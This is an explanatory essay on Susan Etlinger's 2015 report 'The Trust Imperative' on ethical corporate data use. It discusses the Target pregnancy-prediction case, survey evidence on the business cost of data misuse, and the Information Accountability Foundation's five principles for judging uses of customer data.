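# The Trust Imperative: Susan Etlinger's 2015 framework for ethical data use in business

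## What did the report argue, and why did it appear in 2015?

*The Trust Imperative* (2015), subtitled *A Framework for Ethical Data Use*, is a report on how companies use the information they hold about their customers. Susan Etlinger, an industry analyst, wrote it with Jessica Groopman, and the research and consulting firm Altimeter Group published it on 25 June 2015. Etlinger argued that a company's use of data affects whether customers trust it, and that their trust affects the company's reputation and results. She addressed chief executives and gave them five principles for judging their own practices. She took the principles from the Information Accountability Foundation, a privacy-policy research body.

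Altimeter sold advice on the same subject. Charlene Li founded the firm in 2008 after leaving Forrester Research, an older company in the same business, according to VentureBeat's *Marketing firm Prophet acquires Altimeter Group*. Etlinger helped very large companies evaluate new technologies and helped technology vendors refine their product plans, according to a conference biography, Analytics Frontiers' *Susan Etlinger*. Four weeks after the report came out, Daily Research News' *Altimeter Snapped Up by Prophet* (2015) announced that Prophet, a brand and marketing consultancy, had bought the firm. In *A New Chapter*, Li welcomed the sale partly because "our research improves when we can apply it to real client problems." That may well be true, but it also means that Altimeter stood to gain if executives came to see data ethics as a revenue question on which they needed outside help.

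Anyone can read the summary on Altimeter's page for *The Trust Imperative*, and the executive summary, contents list and opening pages are also public. The full text is behind a contact form.

### The Target and baby-catalogue cases

The report opens with two stories about expectant parents and their mail. The better known comes from Charles Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), a New York Times article about the American retailer Target. (The report dates the article to April 2012, but it appeared on 16 February.) Target's marketers wanted to reach women in their second trimester, before birth records became public and competitors began sending offers. They asked Andrew Pole, a company statistician, whether he could identify these women.

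Pole began with the women on Target's baby-shower registry, who had disclosed their due dates, and looked at how their purchases changed as the date approached. They stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first twenty weeks and bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Using purchases of about 25 products, he could give any shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date to within a small window. He then ran the model on every regular female shopper in the national database and produced a list of tens of thousands of names. A woman could be on the list because of her purchases alone, without having told Target she was pregnant.

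The case is best known for Duhigg's story about an angry father. About a year after Pole built the model, Duhigg wrote, a man walked into a store outside Minneapolis, furious that Target had sent his teenage daughter coupons for cribs and baby clothes. He later apologised because she was pregnant and due in August. The evidence for this story is thin. Duhigg heard it from one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. In response to a summary of his reporting, Target said that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but it refused to say which ones.

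Even if the visit took place, the model may have had nothing to do with it. Piatetsky (2014) collected two reasons for doubt in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* Eric Siegel, who ran the conference where Pole first presented the work, pointed out that Target deliberately scattered its baby offers among unrelated ones, so a father leafing through the mailer should have noticed nothing. This is a fair point, but Duhigg does not say whether Target was already disguising the offers when the man came in. Siegel also had a professional interest in the reputation of predictive analytics. Kaiser Fung's explanation was that Target mixed the offers because it knew many of the women on its list were not pregnant. In 2022 Gizmodo reported on a mother who opened a baby retailer's mailer meant for her grown daughter and gently asked whether there was any news, though the daughter was not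 pregnant. If a model makes many wrong guesses, one correct guess about a teenager is little evidence that it predicts well.

Details of the story have changed in retelling. The AI Incident Database's *Target* entry uses the word "allegedly" but places the family in Atlanta. In Duhigg's article, the Atlanta resident is Jenny Ward, a fictional shopper whom an employee made up to illustrate the scoring. The evidence for Pole's model is much stronger, because he described it in public in 2010 and to Duhigg on the record, and Etlinger's argument requires only the model.

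Her other case comes from Alexis Madrigal's *How did the Baby Catalog Know?* (2013), an article in The Atlantic. It begins with a catalogue from the retailer Right Start arriving when his wife was three months pregnant and the couple had not announced it publicly. Madrigal thought at once of Target and its data mining. He asked Right Start, which traced a code on the back cover to a data broker, Marketing Genetics, and told him that the broker had supplied his details based on "past buying behavior". The purchases turned out to be earlier gifts. The broker had sold a list of people who buy things for babies, without predicting a pregnancy, and the timing was a coincidence. The couple were still alarmed, and they could not tell whether the inference was clever or crude without an investigation that few customers would undertake.

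### From data collection to lost revenue

Etlinger began with observations that most readers in 2015 would have accepted. Data collection has become constant and personal. Phones, networked devices and social media record people's attitudes, behaviour and location, often without people knowingly providing anything, so customers have little control. Higginbotham (2015), in *Companies need to share how they use our data*, described the usual choice as accepting the terms of service or doing without the service.

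People say they distrust this arrangement, and Altimeter's own survey found the same. Higginbotham was reporting on Groopman's consumer survey about the "internet of things", meaning everyday objects that collect and transmit data. About 87% of respondents did not know the term, but they understood what fitness trackers and connected cars implied for their data, and 45% had very little or no trust that companies were using such data securely and protecting their privacy. Groopman also found that people disliked both blanket terms of service and constant notices, and preferred a broad explanation at the time of purchase.

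The Trust Imperative then argues that chief executives are right to worry about the problem because distrust has a measurable cost to a company. The argument depends mostly on this last claim, since intimate data, weak control and unhappy customers could all exist without affecting profits.

Etlinger also argued that privacy is contextual. The same fact can be harmless in one setting and intrusive in another, depending on who uses it, for what purpose, and what the person expected when sharing it. "We no longer live in a world where privacy is binary," according to the summary on Altimeter's page. On the binary view, a fact is either secret or public and a customer has either consented or refused, so a ticked box settles the matter. But a cashier who rings up lotion and zinc tablets learns nothing the shopper would mind, while a marketing department that combines those purchases with two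 dozen others learns that she is pregnant. Pole had already noted that "even if you're following the law, you can do things where people get queasy."

There is some evidence that customers do reason this way. For Harvard Business Review's *Customer Data* (2015), current and former executives of the design firm frog surveyed 900 people in five countries. Respondents considered a better product a fair return for their data, but they wanted more if the company used the data to target advertising, and the most if it sold the data. The contextual view is harder to apply than a binary rule, because a company has to guess what customers expect instead of knowing in advance what it may do. Many customers in the same survey also didn't know what data they were sharing. Only 25% knew that their online trail included their location, and only 14% knew that it included their browsing history.

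In the summary, Etlinger mentions artificial intelligence only when predicting that questions about data use would become more urgent and more complex as predictive analytics, virtual reality and AI moved into the mainstream. Her opening cases concern purchase records and mailing lists.

The report's timing had much to do with the spread of connected devices. The frog executives cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that nearly 5 billion connected objects would be in use in 2015, 30% more than the year before. The market for advice also played a part. Frog, which helps clients build products that use personal data, had made much the same case for trust as a competitive advantage in its executives' article a month before Etlinger's report. In June Forrester's *Build Trust Or Die* (2015) told brands that their survival depended on trust and pointed clients to a new study of "contextual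 privacy". Firms still sell such advice. Gartner's *Privacy Trends* (2025) starts from rising consumer distrust and recommends paying people for their data, for example with discounts or loyalty programmes. The firms' agreement is weak evidence for their conclusion, since they all had reason to want it to be true.

### What customers say and what they do

The most detailed attempt to estimate the financial cost of distrust came a year later. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, surveyed more than 8,000 consumers in the United States and five European countries and questioned 140 companies about how they handled data. It announced the main result in June 2016 under the headline *Data Misuse Threatens One Third of Company Revenues From Affected Consumers*. BCG defines misuse as occurring when people are unpleasantly surprised to discover that a company has collected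 data about them or used it for a new purpose, even if the company broke no law and did no harm.

The words "from affected consumers" matter a great deal. BCG's *Bridging the Trust Gap* gives these figures for the United States:

| | Misuse of their own data | Misuse of other people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of consumers who report it | 14% | 6% |
| Share of these who took action | 76% | 71% |
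| Fall in the group's spending, year one | 33% | 30% |

Multiplying each group's share by its fall in spending (0.14 × 33% + 0.06 × 30%) gives about 6.4%, which is within BCG's estimate of a 5–8% loss in total revenue in the first year. BCG expected the loss to fall to 3–5% in the second year and disappear by the third, provided the company did not offend again.

The multiplication suggests that the estimate assumes a fifth of a company's customers would know of a misuse by that company. The survey found only that a fifth of Americans believed data misuse had affected them, and where fewer customers know of a misuse, the loss is smaller. The 33% is also less reliable than it looks. Half of those who acted over their own data said they had cut their spending by 56% on average, and the other half said they had left. If they had all done so at once and for a full year, the group's spending would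 have fallen by far more than 33%. BCG's figure must therefore allow for people who acted late or soon came back, and people remember such dates badly.

BCG also did not check these answers against purchase records. Respondents judged for themselves whether their data had been misused, and someone who left a company in anger is more likely to remember the misuse than someone who was less bothered and stayed. Some of those who left would have gone anyway. The survey is good evidence that a minority of customers feel strongly about unwelcome uses of their data and say they have acted on it, but it gives little support for any particular sum.

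Quint and Rogers (2015), in *What Is the Future of Data Sharing?*, asked people about sharing data, whereas BCG had asked about spending. Their survey for Columbia Business School covered 8,160 people in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and India between 3 and 11 February 2015. Aimia, which runs loyalty schemes and analyses their data, sponsored the school's branding centre and commented on the survey during its development. Of the respondents, 86% wanted more control over the data companies held about them, and 34% had given made-up details to protect themselves. Yet 80% would share at least one piece of data that a company did not require in exchange for reward points.

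That second finding can easily mislead, because the piece of data was usually an email address. Across ten kinds of offer, an average of 54% of Americans would give their email address, but only 18% would give their purchase history and 11% their household income. The finding on trust can mislead too. More than three-quarters of respondents said they were more willing to share with a brand they trusted, but they could answer only "much more", "somewhat more" or "no more" likely, not "less". How much trust a survey finds also depends heavily on how it asks. American respondents named Facebook more often than any other web service as a brand they trusted, but when the frog executives had people rate companies on a scale, social networks came last.

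The 23% whom Quint and Rogers call "resigned" are the group in the Columbia data that fits the business argument least well. They are unhappy about sharing their data but have neither given false details nor tried to limit tracking. Their distrust is real but, as far as the survey shows, does companies little harm.

In a survey described in eMarketer's *Loss of Consumer Trust Can Be Costly*, 15% of low-trust consumers had spent less over the previous twelve months, compared with 4% of high-trust consumers, which also fits Etlinger's thesis. But 43% of the low-trust group had spent more. eMarketer's *Data privacy practices can make or break customer relationships* reports more recent global results from Usercentrics, which sells software for managing customers' consent. In those results, 74% said they would stop using a service that misused their data, and 47% said they had stopped, shifted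 or reduced spending over a brand's use of data for AI. The 47% figure has the advantage of describing past behavior rather than a prediction, but it counts someone who moved a small purchase elsewhere the same as someone who left for good. Agile Brand Guide's *Usercentrics Study* reports that in the American results, discomfort with the use of personal data to train AI barely changed, from 66% to 65%, which Usercentrics attributed to people getting used to the practice.

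Records of customers' actual behavior do not clearly support either side. The frog executives praised Channel 4, a British broadcaster that explains its data policy in a comic video and promises never to sell viewers' data. Eleven million people had registered on its site; 80% of them volunteered their address, and fewer than 0.01% opted out of targeted advertising. Openness may have earned that confidence, but it is also possible that hardly anyone changes a default setting. There is no way to tell without a comparable broadcaster that did not explain its policy.

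Target came closer to running an experiment. Before using Pole's list widely, its marketers mailed different combinations of advertisements to a small random sample of the women on it and tracked how they responded. Some reacted badly to an obvious set of baby offers, much as Etlinger or BCG would have predicted. Target responded by placing advertisements for lawn mowers next to those for nappies, and wine glasses next to infant clothes. An executive told Duhigg that a pregnant woman would use the coupons as long as she did not think anyone had spied on her. Duhigg reports that sales of baby products then "exploded", although Target publishes no figures for the division.

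The damage came from customers finding out about the practice. A company can lower that risk by ending the practice or by hiding it better. If BCG is right that most of the lost revenue returns within two years, hiding it may well be more profitable, so an executive who wants to rule that out needs a reason besides revenue.

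## What do the five principles mean, and where did they come from?

Under Etlinger's principles, an executive asks whether a use of data is beneficial, progressive, sustainable, respectful and fair. The answers do not depend on whether customers ever find out about it. In InfoTrust's February 2016 interview, *Learning From Susan Etlinger*, she said chief executives should start from a framework "using principles from the Information Accountability Foundation (IAF)". The resources listed under the interview include the foundation's paper *A Unified Ethical Frame for Big Data Analysis*.

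That paper predates Etlinger's report by more than eight months. Crompton (2016) linked to a first version with the date 8 October 2014 in its file name, in a talk at an Australasian ethics conference titled *The perfect storm of Big Data capabilities & privacy frameworks*. The IAF also cites the paper, which it dates to 2014, as the source of the five values in its later work.

### Why the IAF wanted more than consent

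A group of companies founded the IAF, and Martin Abrams left a privacy think tank he had run for 13 years to lead it. Abrams explained in *Accountability Is About Values* that the founders made it a non-profit charity so that regulators and civil-society groups could take part in its work. He had proposed values for the use of data some twenty years earlier, as director of consumer policy at TRW Information Systems and Services. The company had wrongly recorded tax bills as liens, or legal claims on property, in many Vermont credit reports. Abrams told the chief executive that staff needed values as well as the law to guide their decisions, and a team of middle managers then agreed on balance, accuracy, security, integrity and communication.

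Abrams thought privacy law had protected people by giving them control over their data and by forbidding particular harms, such as a refusal of credit because of a mistaken record. Control made sense when people handed over a few facts for a stated purpose, and forbidding particular harms made sense when new ones appeared slowly enough for legislators to notice them. He argued that large-scale data analysis had weakened both protections.

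Abrams's classification of data, which Crompton reproduced, helps show the problem with consent. People provide some data themselves, such as when they buy something online. Companies observe other data through cameras or call logs, calculate more, such as a customer's average spending per visit, and infer still more, such as the risk of a disease. People know least about the inferences, and they can hardly agree in advance to one that nobody has yet made. Crompton also quoted Abrams's definition of big data as "the use of personal information in ways not expected by individuals", which would mean that a consent form listing the expected uses will always miss the important ones.

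Abrams did not think legal compliance was enough either. He complained that too many privacy programmes consisted of bureaucratic tasks such as writing notices, and that regulators found it easier to measure technical compliance than to ask whether people had been harmed. He wanted organisations to be accountable, meaning that they should identify and reduce the risks they create for people and be ready to show a regulator how. The Information Accountability Foundation (IAF) did not propose to abolish consent. In its *IAF Consultation Contribution* (2016), a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, it treated consent and accountability as the two pillars of Canadian law but expected the law to rely more on accountability.

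Companies had their own reasons to like this plan. In *Accountability 1.0*, a set of slides presented in Hong Kong two weeks before Etlinger's report appeared, the IAF's Peter Cullen (2015) warned of "reticence risk", meaning that companies would leave useful data alone because they could not tell which uses were acceptable. He promised that a values-based approach would calm regulators, create value and raise customers' trust. The IAF's founders therefore stood to gain from a standard that let them go beyond explicit consent once they had weighed the consequences. Abrams's criticism of consent may still be right, but it matters a good deal how strict the replacement is.

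### The five tests

The definitions here are the IAF's. Cullen's slides give a short checklist for each value. The *Canadian Assessment Framework* (2017) explains the values at length in 26 pages, most of them filled with questions, although Altimeter had told executives that the principles behind trustworthy behaviour are not complex. The IAF wrote the framework to adapt its assessment process to Canadian privacy law. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the IAF planned to involve 20 Canadian companies, and Canada's privacy commissioner supported the project with a grant of up to 50,000 Canadian dollars.

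The IAF separates "thinking with data" from "acting with data". Target's statistician was thinking with data when he worked out which purchases were linked to pregnancy, and its marketers were acting with data when they mailed the coupons. In the thinking stage, the main danger is a false conclusion, especially if the analyst uses totals rather than records of named people. Individuals feel the effects mostly when a company acts, so the IAF tells companies to repeat the assessment before acting.

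A use is beneficial if its benefits justify its risks. The company has to say what problem it wants to solve, what good the solution would do, who would benefit and who would bear the risk. If the people at risk are not the people who benefit, the company should reduce the risk before the analysis begins. The *Canadian Assessment Framework* adds a strict condition: "Benefits to the organization cannot equal or outweigh those of the individual." It is hard to know how to apply this. A bank that prevents fraud may save millions while each customer saves a few dollars, so the bank passes only if it is allowed to add all the customers' savings together.

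"Progressive" here refers to improvement over existing practice, not to politics. The results should be materially better than the company could get without big data, and if a method that uses less data would do as well, the company should consider it. The IAF accepts that an analyst who is still exploring cannot know the size of the improvement, but it expects a company to be better able to measure it by the time it acts. It cites traffic congestion relief, disaster relief and medicine as fields where big data has allowed improvements that other methods could not. It also criticises companies that use big data for marginal gains because it is new and interesting. A use whose benefits exceed its risks can be beneficial, but it is not progressive if a simpler method would have produced the same benefits.

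"Sustainable" refers to how long data and conclusions last, not to the environment. The IAF compares a predictive model to a substance with a half-life. Its predictions gradually become less accurate as customers' habits change. Using a model can also make it less accurate. A shopper who learns that a store treats buying unscented lotion as a sign of pregnancy can pay cash to avoid having the purchase linked to her. A company should ask how long its conclusions will hold, whether it can keep the data current and correct the model, and whether it will still have the data when it wants to act. A contract may allow a company to study anonymous records but forbid it to use them to make decisions about people.

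Sustainability becomes an ethical issue as well as an engineering one when a company keeps making decisions about people with a model that no longer describes them accurately.

To be respectful, a company must keep to the context in which the data originated, including any promises or contracts that came with it, and consider the interests of everyone involved. This is close to Etlinger's view that privacy is contextual. In a passage the IAF quotes, Canada's privacy commissioner pointed out a weakness in this principle, which is that whoever defines the original context decides how many later uses count as respectful. For example, a supermarket that writes its own terms can do little else with purchase records if it says they are "to calculate reward points", but nearly anything if it says they are "to improve our services and those of our partners".

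In her interview with InfoTrust, Etlinger defined respect more narrowly, as telling people what data a company gathers about them. A company could meet that standard by disclosing an intrusive practice and continuing it. But she also wanted companies to let people opt out, ensure that customers benefit and avoid harming them inadvertently. Together, her demands are much closer to the IAF's.

Fairness concerns the results of the analysis. Canadian law forbids discrimination by race, religion, age and sex, among other grounds. A model can predict these characteristics from other data, so deleting the "race" column is not enough to prevent discrimination. Cullen's checklist covers labelling and "predestination" as well as discrimination. If a college's model marks a student as likely to drop out and her teachers then give her less attention, the prediction may help cause her to drop out. The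 IAF also considers it unfair to withhold the benefits of data from people who need them. That is reasonable in medicine, for example, but it means a company can also cite fairness to justify going ahead with an analysis.

A supermarket with a loyalty card could pass or fail each test:

| Principle | A use that passes | A use that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | Warning shoppers that a food they bought is unsafe | Selling records of alcohol purchases to a life insurer, which may raise the shoppers' premiums |
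| Progressive | Finding those shoppers through their cards, because posters in the shop would miss most of them | Tracking phones through the aisles to count visitors, when a counter at the door would do |
| Sustainable | Rechecking a model of customers' tastes every few months and dropping it when it fails | Sending baby offers for years on the strength of one old prediction |
| Respectful | Using purchases to set the discounts that the sign-up form mentioned | Passing a shopper's purchases to her employer |
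| Fair | Comparing the discounts that different ethnic groups receive and correcting unjustified gaps | Withholding discounts from certain postcodes when this mostly excludes one ethnic group |

### When the principles conflict

The "fair" and "respectful" principles can conflict. To show that its discounts are fair across ethnic groups, a supermarket has to know or estimate its customers' ethnicity. That may not be respectful, since few customers would have expected it when they applied for a loyalty card. "Sustainable" and "progressive" can also conflict, because a model stays accurate only if the company keeps collecting fresh data, while the progressive test favours collecting less.

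Conflicts between groups of customers are harder to resolve. Suppose a bank's new model for blocking suspicious payments protects most customers better than the old system, but wrongly blocks recent immigrants far more often than other customers because they have short financial histories and send more money abroad. The model is beneficial and progressive, but it is probably not fair.

Under the IAF's procedure, the bank lists everyone the model affects, looks for subgroups it affects differently, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, including the harm from false alarms. It then tries to reduce the harm, perhaps by texting the customer to confirm a payment before blocking it. Finally, it asks whether the benefits balance the remaining risks. This may well be enough, because many apparent conflicts between principles are fixable design faults.

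If a serious harm remains, the procedure does not settle what to do. The *Canadian Assessment Framework* states, "No score is generated that makes decisions for users." Its closest thing to a priority rule is that individuals' rights come before the organisation's interests, although one IAF passage limits this to "certain circumstances". Such a rule could stop the bank from putting its profits ahead of its customers, but it helps much less when some customers gain and others lose, since they all have rights. Under the IAF's account of "beneficial", benefits to all individuals or to society as a whole can even make up for risks to some, which favours the majority.

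The law sometimes decides the case. The IAF calls it unjust to infer a protected characteristic and base a decision on it, and national origin is protected in Canada. If the model works by picking out immigrants, the bank should not use it, however many other customers it protects. But a model might treat night-shift workers just as badly because they shop at odd hours, and since they have no such protection, their treatment depends on the bank's judgement.

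Abrams suggested a stricter condition when he told the IAPP that "those folks who bear risk have to get a benefit", and that the company must be able to demonstrate it. This would rule out selling alcohol records to insurers but not using the bank's model, because immigrants also get some protection from fraud, even though their payments are blocked more often than other customers'. Neither Abrams's condition nor the IAF's procedure specifies how much worse the balance of risk and benefit may be for a minority than for everyone else, which is what a fairness principle most needs to specify.

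What the company does get from the process is a record of its reasoning, which it can show to a regulator. Asked whether organisations that want to make a profit should be judging such matters at all, Abrams admitted to "a real concern about corporate paternalism". His answer was that regulators would oversee the companies' judgements and were gaining the power to do so. The five values therefore depend on an active regulator more than their wording suggests. An executive who took them from Etlinger's report and applied them privately would be working without the check that Abrams himself relied on. (One regulator, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, later adopted three of the five terms.)

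### The Big Boulder draft code

Etlinger also belonged to the Big Boulder Initiative, an industry body for companies that deal in social data (what people post and do on social media). The group was writing a code of ethics, and it posted a draft on 14 November, five weeks after the date on the IAF's paper. Shulman (2014) invited researchers to comment on that draft in *Version 2 of a Draft Code of Ethics for the Social Data Industry*.

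The code is narrower than the IAF's frame and often more specific. Responsible Data, a website on the ethics of data use, summarised the code's provisions on privacy, transparency and education. Under these provisions, companies should respect people's implicit privacy preferences as well as their settings, for example by blurring the name when they broadcast someone's post. People should be able to correct their personal data. Anyone who supplies social data should say how they collected it, and the whole industry should take responsibility for handling posts that users have deleted.

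The rule about blurring names applies much the same idea as "respectful" to a particular situation, and an outsider can check whether a broadcaster followed it. It is far harder to check whether a bank respected the interests of all parties. But none of the provisions in Responsible Data's summary would have helped Target decide whether to predict pregnancies from shopping records, or helped the bank decide what to do about its immigrant customers. Etlinger was writing for chief executives in every industry, and the IAF's general questions were the more useful choice for them, as long as someone in the company could turn those questions into decisions.

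## What did the report ask companies to do, and was it enough?

Etlinger turned the principles into questions for companies to ask at each stage of collecting and analysing data. In its abstract, Altimeter calls this framework the most important part of the report. When InfoTrust asked her how a company should begin, she suggested asking whether the way it collects data is beneficial to consumers, fair and respectful.

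Repeating the questions is useful because a company can pass at one stage and fail at the next. Target had ordinary reasons to record what its customers bought. Its trouble started when it searched those records for signs of pregnancy, which a review of data collection alone would probably have missed.

Etlinger defined ethical use as "symmetry" between the people who produce data and those who use it. She seems to have meant a fair exchange that both sides understand, because she asked for mutual benefit, fairness and respect. A company breaks this symmetry if it takes people's data without their knowledge or understanding, or uses it for purposes that could harm them. Symmetry can't mean equality, since a retailer with millions of records will always know more about a shopper than the shopper knows about the retailer.

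Mutual benefit alone is a weak standard. McCoy, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data*, point out that one party can exploit another even when both agree to a deal and gain from it. If a company earns fifty dollars from a shopper's data and gives her a fifty-cent coupon, both have benefited. Whether the exchange is symmetrical depends on what counts as fair, and Etlinger did not tell InfoTrust how to measure fairness.

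### Etlinger's demands

Etlinger's more concrete demands began with disclosure, customer benefit and an opt-out. Altimeter's page for the report also says that "opaque, pro forma terms of service do not suffice." Etlinger told InfoTrust that customers should have a consistent experience, which presumably means the product should not get worse for those who opt out.

An opt-out still requires customers to act if they don't want their data shared. McCoy and colleagues suggest that companies ask permission before sharing data for a valuable purpose such as medical research, and stop sharing it for purposes of little social value. The genetics company 23andMe reported that 80% of its users opted in to its research, so a company can ask first and still get data from most users, at least when they see the point of the request.

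Etlinger also advised against collecting data without a clear business case. She said that extra data costs money to store and exposes more information in a breach, though companies tend to assume it will allow more analysis. The advice is sensible but sets a weak ethical limit, because a company can have an excellent business case for selling people's medical histories. McCoy and colleagues would let a company collect only the data it needs for the product a person requested, or data the person would reasonably expect it to collect. An app that maps runs could record a user's location during a run but not for the rest of the day.

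Even Etlinger's weaker rule conflicts with the way many companies work. For *Business Data Ethics* (2024), Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues interviewed 23 people who managed data ethics at companies or advised on it, as part of research from 2017 to 2019. Interviewees said that companies often decide what they want to learn from a dataset only after assembling it. InfoTrust's interviewer raised a similar problem, and Etlinger saw merit on both sides. Analysts may not want to know the goal in case it influences their methods, while the manager who will use the results has to narrow the question. She wanted them to decide on data strategy together, along with the people responsible for security and storage.

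Shared decisions help only if people speak up. According to an interview on Think with Google, younger employees under pressure to deliver may keep quiet about a problem because they don't want to slow the work down.

Finally, Etlinger recommended scenario planning, in which a company imagines what could happen if it used data in a certain way. Her example was Target, and she wondered who would have foreseen the father's discovery of the coupons. Someone at Target could have, since other people in a household see the mail. She also wanted companies to weigh the risk of not using the data, because a competitor might overtake them or customers might become unhappy for some other reason. That is reasonable, but the two risks often fall on different people. The company bears most of the lost profit if it holds back, while its customers bear most of the harm if it goes ahead, so a company that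 counts only its own gains and losses will go ahead too often.

In *Tackling the ethical challenges of big data*, a December 2016 interview, Etlinger asked of image recognition, "given that you can do that, should you do that?" She wanted companies to pause before adopting such technology, but not to stop. She acknowledged that algorithms are hard to understand and that companies keep theirs secret for competitive reasons. This limits what disclosure can do, since a company may tell customers what it collects but be unable or unwilling to explain what it will infer.

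### Data from a refrigerator

Etlinger gave the example of a company that relies on shopper data and wants to know what food people keep in their refrigerators. Suppose it sells a refrigerator with a camera inside, which keeps a shopping list and reorders food. The table follows the data life cycle, the stages data passes through in a company from collection to deletion. Etlinger asked the questions about collection and use. The question about sharing comes from Samantha White's *6 Ethical Questions About Big Data*, which advises companies to check the standards of the firms they exchange data with. The other questions and all the answers are illustrations.

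| Stage | Question | Acceptable answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection (Etlinger) | How do we tell people what we collect, and how can they opt out? | The set-up screen shows a sample photograph, and the refrigerator works normally with the camera off | The terms of service mention "usage data", and turning off the camera cancels the warranty |
| Analysis (illustration) | Do the data mean what we think they mean? | An empty shelf prompts the app to ask whether the owner wants more milk | The company labels owners of empty refrigerators as poor, though some are on holiday |
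| Use (Etlinger) | How do customers benefit, and could we harm them inadvertently? | The app warns the owner that food is about to spoil | The app shows diabetic recipes on the kitchen screen because the camera has spotted insulin |
| Sharing (White) | Do the firms that receive the data meet similar standards? | A delivery firm receives the order but no photographs | A data broker buys the full contents list and may resell it |
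| Storage (illustration) | Do we still need the data, given what a breach would reveal? | The company deletes each photograph after updating the list | The company keeps every photograph in case it proves useful |
| Deletion (illustration) | What remains when a customer leaves? | The company erases the customer's history and has the delivery firm do the same | The company closes the account but keeps the history under the refrigerator's serial number |

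The insulin example shows why a company should ask the questions again at a later stage. The owner agreed to the camera and wanted help with shopping, and the recipes may be useful to her, but her guests can now learn about her illness from the kitchen screen.

The exchange between company and customer also leaves out other people. A flatmate's food appears in the photographs although he never saw the set-up screen. McCoy and colleagues discuss this as a "privacy externality", in which one person's data reveals something about others. Etlinger's symmetry covers the flatmate if he counts as a producer of the data, but only the owner would receive the disclosure and the opt-out.

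The company also cannot solve everything by removing names. *Business Ethics and Big Data* (2016), a briefing by the Institute of Business Ethics, warns that companies often cannot guarantee anonymity and have little control over a dataset once they share it. Companies also commonly keep data indefinitely. McCoy and colleagues cite a study of consumer genetic-testing companies in which 45% of privacy policies said the company would keep genetic data indefinitely or until the customer asked for it to be deleted.

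### How companies measured up

Few companies met Etlinger's demands. Of the 140 companies that BCG surveyed in 2015, 76% had a privacy policy and 54% had separate internal principles for using data. Only 4% let customers control what data the company collected, and only 4% let them control how the company used it. None sent customers regular updates about the data it held on them, and 38% gave customers no way to look this up. The companies estimated that 36% of their customers knew what data the companies held on them, but only 10% of consumers said they knew.

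Etlinger addressed chief executives, but they usually weren't in charge of their companies' guiding principles. Of the companies that had such principles, 59% made legal or IT teams responsible for them, while 34% chose operating or executive teams.

BCG concluded that companies were careless about informing customers but too cautious about new uses of data. For example, 80% of consumers would accept companies using their data to market other firms' products, while only 50% of companies thought this acceptable. But the consumers' answer assumed that companies would inform them properly and give them some control, and few companies did. The survey therefore supports Etlinger's call for disclosure and choice better than it supports using more data.

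Many companies still had no formal ethics review by 2019. In Hirsch and colleagues' survey, a third of respondents said their company used a committee or similar body to identify ethical risks, which comes close to the shared decisions Etlinger wanted. About 41% had only an informal review or no process at all. The IAF was among the groups that sent the survey to their members, so these companies probably took data ethics more seriously than most.

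### Reception

Etlinger's report attracted little public discussion. GovLab, a research centre that studies governance, listed it in a research collection and in its Living Library, but both entries only reproduced Altimeter's summary. InfoTrust's interviewer had read the framework and thought that many organisations neglected or misunderstood ethical data use. No company appears to have said publicly that it adopted the framework, and no academic review or test of its results is known.

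Marketers may not have remembered the report for long. Altimeter told companies in 2015 to treat data as a fundamental part of brand strategy, but Think with Google's interviewer described a later publication by the World Federation of Advertisers as "the world's first guide on data ethics for brands". The interviewer may only have been complimenting the guest, who had worked on the guide.

### Why would a company comply?

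A company can ignore the answers to Etlinger's questions if it dislikes them. McCoy and colleagues consider self-regulation inadequate on its own and point to its poor record in privacy. They still think it is worth improving, because the United States lacks a comprehensive federal privacy law and even a strong regulator has limited capacity. It can demand to see an assessment, but it can't watch every product decision or easily tell whether staff took the questions seriously.

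This is a good defence of voluntary ethics as an addition to the law, but a poor one of voluntary ethics as a substitute, which some companies wanted. According to Hirsch and colleagues' interviewees, some hoped to prevent strict regulation by showing they could restrain themselves.

Etlinger's business case gives companies a reason to comply only if customers can find out about misuse, and BCG's 10% figure suggests that most know little about the data companies hold. Companies do seem to respond to publicity. In Hirsch and colleagues' survey, more than 75% of companies whose industries had faced critical media coverage had a policy on the risks of big data, compared with 40% of the others, though the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant.

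Even well-informed customers may have no alternative. McCoy and colleagues note that people can't realistically refuse data collection if they need a website to apply for a job or claim a government benefit.

Employees and business partners can see more than customers can, and they can also apply pressure. One of Hirsch and colleagues' interviewees said that companies signing large contracts for customer-management software read every word about how the supplier handles data. In 2018 Google announced that it would drop a Pentagon AI contract after its employees objected. But a few months later Microsoft and Amazon said they were willing to work on military AI, so one company's restraint may only move the work to a competitor.

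A company can also earn trust without deserving it. A lawyer told Hirsch and colleagues about warning clients that a plan, though legal, might lead to a damaging newspaper article, then helping them find another way to reach the same business goal. The new plan might be less likely to make the news without being less harmful.

Many companies may also get no credit for limiting how they share data. In BCG's survey, 4% of companies said they let other firms use data linked to customers' names, but consumers thought 19% did. If the companies answered honestly, consumers overestimated how common the practice was.

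Etlinger could fairly reply that a harmful use of data breaks symmetry even if customers remain perfectly content.

### Deciding hard cases

Hirsch and colleagues describe a company that issued credit cards to people who would not usually qualify for one. It found that customers who later defaulted had used their cards more often for marriage counselling, among other things, so it halved the credit limits of current customers with similar spending. The model itself was legal. (The Federal Trade Commission took action because the company had misrepresented what it was doing.)

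Etlinger's questions identify the relevant considerations in this case but don't settle it. Fewer defaults could let the company lend to more people at lower rates, and a lower limit may save some customers from debts they can't repay. On the other hand, the model penalises people for trying to save their marriages. Disclosure would end the deception but might discourage more customers from seeking counselling.

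In practice, companies mostly decided such cases by intuition. Only three of the 14 company employees Hirsch and colleagues interviewed mentioned formal principles when explaining how their companies made decisions. Others asked whether a plan felt creepy, whether their mother would approve or how it would look in a newspaper. One technology company tried to turn its principles into a reusable set of questions and gave up when the list reached 34 pages.

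That failure counts against using a list of questions to make decisions, but less against using one to notice problems. A short list can make engineers think about people they would otherwise have overlooked, and another interviewee considered this the main value of principles. Someone must still decide what to do about any problem the list reveals.

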